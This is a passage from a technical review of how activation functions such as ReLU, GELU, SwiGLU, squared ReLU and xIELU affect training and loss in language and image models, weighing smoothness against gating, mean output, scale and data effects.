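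*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) follows the covariance eigenvalues of CIFAR-10 images through the layers of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a 20-layer residual network, before and after training. In every layer, the eigenvalues ranked 11 to 200 stayed close to a power law, but its exponent changed from layer to layer in ways that depended on the architecture and on training.

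## Activation choice in trained language and image models

Changing the activation function of a large language model usually changes its final loss by less than 3%, and smoothness accounts for at most a small part of that change. The functions in use also differ in whether they contain a gate, their average output, and how they respond to the scale of their inputs. Each of these differences can change the loss even when smoothness stays the same.

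### What would count as evidence

A fair test of smoothness would train networks of the same size on the same data and change only the activation function. It would tune the learning rate for each function, because a rate that suits one can be too high for another. This is because activation functions differ in gain, the factor by which they enlarge or shrink a signal. It would also repeat each run with several random seeds, since the differences in performance between functions are small.

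Testing the kernel predictions would also require recording when each network learns each pattern, because two networks can learn in different orders and still finish with the same loss. Comparisons of language models almost never include such a record, so most of the evidence concerns final loss.

The kernel theory predicts only small differences between activation functions in these models. The layers that contain the activation functions typically have 4,096 inputs in a model with 8 billion parameters. If those inputs were spread evenly over a sphere, the NTK's eigenvalues would fall as k^−4096 for ReLU and k^−4098 for squared ReLU. Text surely occupies far fewer dimensions than that, but in the earlier estimates for evenly spread points, the gap between smooth and non-smooth functions had mostly disappeared by ten dimensions. Finding small differences is a weak test of the theory, because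 they would also be expected if the theory didn't apply to language models.

Part of the theory carries over to networks that learn features, because the eigenvalues of the current kernel still determine how fast each part of the error shrinks. It is less clear why a changing kernel should keep favoring smooth patterns. In *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on how many parameter settings produce the same function. Noisy training tends to end up at functions that many settings can produce. They show that this noise pushes the kernel toward having its largest eigenvalues on the changes to the function that reduce this number least. In a ReLU network these are the smooth changes, because they require the least rearrangement of the units' corners. The effect grows with the noise in training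 and disappears without it. The smoothness part of the theory covers only ReLU, so it doesn't predict whether a GELU network would learn in a different order.

### GELU, SwiGLU and squared ReLU

A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates attention layers with feed-forward blocks. The attention layers move information between positions in the text. The feed-forward blocks process each position separately and contain the activation functions. The original transformer used ReLU. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, which then became the standard choice, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) recounts.

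In those models, a feed-forward block multiplies its input by a matrix, applies the activation function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020, adds a third matrix:

output = W_down · [(W_up x) ⊙ SiLU(W_gate x)]

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of SiLU(W_gate x) acts as a gate that lets through or holds back the matching entry of W_up x. The third matrix adds parameters, so engineers usually make the block a third narrower to keep the total the same. According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU remains the most widely used gated design in language models, and Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all use it.

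Squared ReLU, max(0, x)², has no gate. David So and colleagues found it in 2021 with an automated search over model designs. NVIDIA uses it in its open models, including the 8- and 56-billion-parameter models in *Nemotron-H* (2025) and the 31.6-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025).

The Swiss project behind *Apertus* (2025) chose a third function, xIELU, for its open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters:

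- αₚx² + x/2 for positive x
- αₙ(e^x − 1 − x) + x/2 for negative x

Training adjusts αₚ and αₙ separately in each layer. The slope at zero is 1/2 on both sides, but the second derivative jumps from αₙ to 2αₚ. The smoothness order is therefore 2, as for squared ReLU and CELU, unless training makes αₙ equal to 2αₚ.

| Activation function | Gate | s | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | no | ∞ | BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 |
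| SwiGLU | yes | ∞ | Qwen3, Llama 3, Mistral |
| Squared ReLU | no | 2 | Nemotron-H, Nemotron 3 Nano |
| xIELU | no | 2, in general | Apertus |

(For SwiGLU, s is the order of the gate function, SiLU.)

Model builders give mostly practical reasons for these choices. The Apertus team chose xIELU because it lowered the loss in a test run. Squared ReLU appeals to engineers because many of its outputs are exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) measured 93% zeros in Nemotron-H-8B. In a 162-million-parameter model, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training. Some graphics processors can skip half of the multiplications if at least two of every four neighboring values are zero, and *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) adopted squared ReLU for that reason. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues argued in 2023 for a return to plain ReLU on similar grounds, since it reduced computation with little loss of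 accuracy.

An unusual function also requires extra engineering work. With some versions of the software, xIELU's original code stopped the Apertus training program from compiling. Engineers at the supercomputing center then wrote a custom version for its graphics processors, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

### Large training runs

*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) compared squared ReLU with SwiGLU at six model sizes, with equal parameter counts and computation. The table gives the validation loss.

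| Parameters | Training tokens | Squared ReLU | SwiGLU | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 1.588 | 1.582 | 0.38% |
| 2 billion | 140 billion | 1.483 | 1.473 | 0.64% |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 1.393 | 1.386 | 0.49% |
| 7 billion | 310 billion | 1.331 | 1.322 | 0.65% |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 1.249 | 1.237 | 0.94% |
| 30 billion | 1 trillion | 1.175 | 1.166 | 0.82% |

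SwiGLU did better at every size, and its lead tended to grow. It ran up to 5% slower, but Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that a 1% lower loss is worth 20 to 25% of the training time, so they recommend SwiGLU. It was both the smoother function and the one with a gate, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of smoothness and gating.

The Apertus team got the opposite result. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, replacing SwiGLU with xIELU lowered the training loss from 2.037 to 1.997, or about 2%. The team widened the block from 8,192 to 12,288 units to keep the number of parameters equal. xIELU, which has no gate and a jump in its second derivative, beat SwiGLU, which is gated and analytic, so neither smoothness nor gating alone can settle such comparisons. Unlike squared ReLU, xIELU responds to negative inputs and has trainable coefficients. The two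 projects also used different architectures and optimizers.

*Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025) found no difference in accuracy between squared ReLU and SwiGLU. This does not necessarily contradict Loshchilov and Ginsburg's results, because noise in benchmark scores can easily hide a difference of less than 1% in loss.

The closest thing to a test of a kink at scale comes from a paper with a different purpose. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, wanted to prevent instability. When both projections in a SwiGLU block are large, their product grows roughly as the square of the input, which can produce numbers too large for the 8-bit formats that speed up training. PowLU keeps SiLU as the gate for negative inputs but replaces it for positive inputs with

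z^(3/(√z + 1)) / (1 + e^−z)

This gate never exceeds about 5.3, whereas SiLU grows without limit. The change also introduces a kink, which the paper does not discuss. SiLU has a slope of 1/2 at zero, while the new formula starts out with a slope of 0. (Jiang and colleagues prove that PowLU is differentiable, but they treat the two projections as the same number. In the network they are different numbers, and the gate has a corner like ReLU's.)

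PowLU's kink did no visible harm. For models with 26 to 368 million active parameters, the loss curves of PowLU and SwiGLU almost overlapped. A model with 7.9 billion total parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens, scored higher with PowLU than with SwiGLU on 14 of 17 benchmarks. In 8-bit training, the SwiGLU model's loss spiked suddenly, mostly after 76,200 steps, while a 16-bit SwiGLU run stayed stable. Jiang and colleagues report fewer spikes after switching to PowLU partway through training. The number format and the size of the gate's output mattered more here than whether the gate had a kink.

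### Mean output

ReLU, GELU and SiLU produce mostly positive outputs, so their average output is above zero. In *Rethinking Activation Functions* (October 2026), Peng, Zheng and Liu tested how this affects training by subtracting a fixed number b, equal to the average output at the start of training, from every output of the activation function.

Subtracting a constant from the activation function changes none of its derivatives, so its smoothness order and every Hermite coefficient except c₀ stay the same. Any difference in training must therefore come from something other than smoothness.

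In the main experiment, a fixed "teacher" network with random weights generated the targets, and two "student" networks of the same design learned to reproduce them. The students had identical starting weights, data and settings. The student with the ordinary activation function learned faster at first, but the student with the shifted one reached a lower final loss, even though the teacher also used the ordinary function.

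The table gives the average outputs that Peng and colleagues calculated for pre-activations with variance 1/3. The last column, which follows from the same assumptions, gives the share of the average squared output due to the mean.

| Activation function | s | Average output | Share of squared output |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | ∞ | 0 | 0% |
| SiLU | ∞ | 0.077 | 6% |
| GELU | ∞ | 0.115 | 11% |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.230 | 32% |
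| Sigmoid | ∞ | 0.500 | 93% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU removes the kink and halves the average output. If GELU performs better in an experiment, the result does not show which change helped. The smallest and largest shares in the table both belong to analytic functions, so the mean does not consistently rise or fall with smoothness.

The kernel picture suggests why a large mean could help early and hurt later. Suppose that only the weights after the activation function are trained, with the squared loss. The curvature of the loss is then given by the matrix

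Σ + (μ − b)² · 11ᵀ

where Σ is the covariance of the units' outputs, μ is their average, and 11ᵀ is a matrix filled with ones. With m units, the second term alone has an eigenvalue of m(μ − b)², which can be far larger than the others. The network learns quickly along this direction, in which all the weights change together. But a large eigenvalue also makes training unstable unless the learning rate is low, and a low rate slows down everything else. Setting b = μ removes the term. Peng and colleagues measured a much flatter loss in the shifted student throughout training, although they say that they do not yet have a complete explanation.

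In a second experiment, Peng and colleagues trained a network to compress and reconstruct images, then replaced the 512 numbers at each position of the compressed image with their mean. Early in training, these means alone produced a recognizable picture with rough structure, color and texture. Later, the network relied on them less. A shifted network made little use of them at any stage. The experiment shows what a network learns at different stages of training, but it does not measure frequency.

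For larger models, a fixed shift was not enough, because the mean changed quickly and differed between layers. Peng and colleagues instead subtracted the current mean across all the units of a layer. With this change, an image classifier (ViT-Base, trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet) learned more slowly at first but finished with a lower test loss and higher accuracy. An image generator also improved. In GPT-2 Small, trained for 300,000 steps, the change lowered the loss by about 0.01. The unmodified GPT-2 had no early advantage, possibly because its initial weights are small.

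Gating also removes the mean, which is another possible explanation for SwiGLU's success. At the start of training, W_up x averages zero and is independent of W_gate x, so the gated product averages zero for any gate function. The layer's NNGP kernel is the ungated kernel multiplied by ρ, the correlation between the two inputs. This raises every term by one power, so no constant term remains. The fractional power at ρ = 1 stays the same, so the eigenvalues still decay at the same rate at high frequencies. For squared ReLU, the mean accounts for 17% of the average squared output. Loshchilov and Ginsburg's comparison therefore changed the mean along with the gate and the smoothness.

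A positive mean also shifts the pre-activations during training. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) proved in *Bug or Feature²* that in a ReLU network with random initial weights, gradient descent lowers the positive pre-activations on average. This happens because the random output weights give the network's initial output a random error, and a positive activation adds to that error on average. The same drift appeared with GELU and SiLU, and even with purely random training data. In most of their networks, 60 to 80% of the pre-activations ended up negative, and in a small GPT with ReLU, nearly 90% of the outputs were zero.

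A normal distribution with 90% of its values below zero has an average of about −1.3 standard deviations, whereas the kernel formulas assume an average of zero. After the drift, the trained units effectively use a shifted activation function with the same smoothness order but different Hermite coefficients.

Shvetsov and colleagues also found that squared ReLU is highly sensitive to normalization. It beat ReLU and GELU in the small GPT over three seeds, but it worked well only with RMSNorm or the similar LayerNorm, and did worse with batch normalization or no normalization.

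### Scale and saturation

GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) are both analytic, and they are nearly the same function at different scales, since GELU(x) is close to SiLU(1.7x)/1.7. Yet *SG-Blend* (2025) reports a perplexity of 49.5 for GELU and 52.3 for SiLU in a model with 25 million parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A version of SiLU with an adjustable parameter reached 49.8, which closes most of the gap. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the comparison illustrates how a difference in scale can look like a difference in shape.

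*IGLU* (2026) trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles and reached a perplexity of 15.73 with ReLU, which has a kink, and 15.82 with GELU, which is smooth. The paper's own activation function, IGLU, has a parameter σ. It beat both at σ = 5, but at σ = 0.1 its perplexity was 16.69. (The loss reported for σ = 0.1 corresponds to a perplexity of about 19.9, so one of the two numbers is wrong.) With either number, the choice of σ made at least ten times as much difference as the choice between ReLU and GELU.

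*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) replaced SiLU with a gate that closes again for large positive inputs, and controlled for scale by rescaling the gate to match SwiGLU's average output size. In a model with 9 million parameters, the new gate lowered the loss by 0.1% with the rescaling and 0.5% without it, so the change in scale had nearly four times as much effect as the change in shape. These models are tiny, and their losses of around 5.7 are high, but any comparison that does not match scales also mixes the effects of scale and shape.

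Saturation also confounds comparisons between smooth and non-smooth activations. Tanh and the sigmoid flatten out for large inputs in both directions, so their slopes nearly vanish there and a unit stops learning. ReLU, GELU and SiLU flatten out only for negative inputs. A ReLU network may therefore beat a tanh network because of this difference rather than because of ReLU's kink. Loshchilov and Ginsburg added trainable scaling factors to their blocks partly because GELU and SwiGLU need inputs of a suitable size to remain nonlinear, whereas scaling the input of squared ReLU only multiplies its output.

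### Smoothed ReLU in image classifiers

The clearest effect of smoothing in trained networks comes from the image classifiers of Mehrpanah and colleagues, whose gradients varied more rapidly from pixel to pixel as the activation function approached ReLU. In practice, they used the softplus function,

ln(1 + e^(βx))/β

as an approximation to a blurred ReLU. A larger β makes the bend sharper, and the function becomes ReLU as β goes to infinity. The paper calls β the smoothness parameter, which is easy to misread because larger values make the function less smooth.

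A map of the gradient shows which pixels affect a classifier's output most, so people use it to explain the classifier's decision. These maps look grainy for ReLU networks. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace the graininess to the slowly decaying tail of the ReLU kernel, which they approximate with the Laplace kernel. For convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, the average frequency of the gradient map was 0.390 × 10⁻⁴ with ReLU and 0.202 × 10⁻⁴ with β = 0.9.

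A common remedy is to average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Averaging lowered the frequency to 0.286 × 10⁻⁴ for the ReLU network, so the cleaner map partly describes a smoother function than the one the network computes. The frequency changed by only 3% for the softplus network because there was little fine detail to remove.

Smoothing also made the networks learn more slowly. To compare equally accurate networks, Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy (60% on Imagenette and 70% on CIFAR-10). When they instead trained for about 200 epochs without this limit, the smoother networks ended with lower validation accuracy, and the trend in frequency was less clear. One would expect this if smoothing prevents a network from learning useful fine detail.

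But β affects softplus's mean output as well as the sharpness of its bend. Softplus is positive everywhere, and with pre-activations of variance 1, the mean accounts for about three quarters of its average squared output at β = 0.9, compared with 32% for ReLU. All networks trained on a given dataset also used the same learning rate, which may have suited ReLU better. Batch normalization strengthened the high frequencies considerably, and skip connections strengthened them slightly.

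In 2024, Damien Teney and colleagues gave networks random weights and measured how complex the resulting functions were. ReLU networks produced simple functions over a wide range of weight sizes, and GELU and SiLU networks behaved similarly. Networks with tanh or sine produced more complex functions as the weights grew. This grouping follows the overall shape of the activation functions rather than their smoothness, since GELU, SiLU, tanh and sine are all analytic. It also fits the earlier finding that GELU becomes ReLU-like when its inputs are large.

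A 2025 follow-up used an algorithm to design the activation function for each task. For image classification, the best functions it found were nearly identical to ReLU and GELU. For tabular data and some regression tasks, it found functions that favored more complex solutions and did better than ReLU. The usefulness of a bias toward simple solutions thus depends on the data, as in the experiments with noisy labels.

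### Smoothness against gating, tuning and data

The best evidence that smoothness helps comes from comparing gated language models that differ only in the gate's activation function. All gated units start with an average output of zero, so differences in the mean don't confound the comparison. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) made this comparison for a modified gated design with all other settings fixed. The GELU gate had the highest average accuracy without examples in the prompt (46.7%), the SiLU gate had the lowest perplexity, and the ReLU gate was slightly weaker. Although *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses ReLU gates because their zeros save computation, it also reports that SiLU brings "minor but consistent benefits".

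In Shazeer's original experiments, smoothness affected the loss much less than gating did. Without a gate, the final losses were 1.677 for ReLU, 1.679 for GELU and 1.683 for SiLU, so the smooth functions had no advantage. With a gate, the losses were 1.645 for ReLU, 1.633 for GELU and 1.636 for SiLU. Adding a gate to ReLU lowered the loss by 0.032, and making the gate smooth lowered it by a further 0.009 to 0.012.

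Even this last step may not be due to smoothness. A ReLU gate outputs zero for negative inputs, so a closed gate receives no gradient and cannot learn from that example, while GELU and SiLU gates still receive a small gradient. Testing LeakyReLU gates could separate the two explanations, because LeakyReLU has a kink but still passes a gradient for negative inputs. If they performed as well as SiLU gates, the cause would be ReLU's zero gradient rather than its kink.

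Changes to the rest of the training recipe often matter more than the activation function. Loshchilov and Ginsburg normalized the weights and changed the optimizer, which lowered the validation loss by 2.6 to 3.4%, roughly three to nine times the gain from SwiGLU. In *Apertus*, a new optimizer alone lowered the loss from 2.037 to 2.002, almost as much as xIELU did. *Speedrunning ImageNet Diffusion* (2025) tested SwiGLU, squared ReLU and xIELU in an image generator. SwiGLU brought a marginal improvement and slowed training. A change to the attention layers helped more than squared ReLU, and the two did not combine well, so the final model kept GELU.

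The strongest evidence that the data can matter more than the activation function comes from work on time series. In *FreIE*, Sun, Ling and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs, which read a series one step at a time, on sums of sine waves. The networks learned low frequencies first with both ReLU and tanh. They then tried the Ricker function, a smooth bump with a dip on either side, which earlier work had recommended for reducing this bias toward low frequencies. It reduced the bias on some signals but had a negligible effect on more complex ones. Its width, which the user has to set, strongly affected training speed and the final result.

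They also compared forecasting models on real measurements from electrical transformers. Nearly all of the models had larger errors at high frequencies than at low ones. DLinear has no activation function, yet its error was 0.56 in the lowest tenth of the frequencies and 1.77 in the upper half. These are errors after training, and rapid fluctuations may simply be harder to forecast, so the result does not establish which frequencies the models learned first. But a linear model can have a spectral bias too. Under gradient descent, it learns each pattern at a speed proportional to the variance of the data along that pattern. If slow changes account for most of the variance in a series, the model learns them first.
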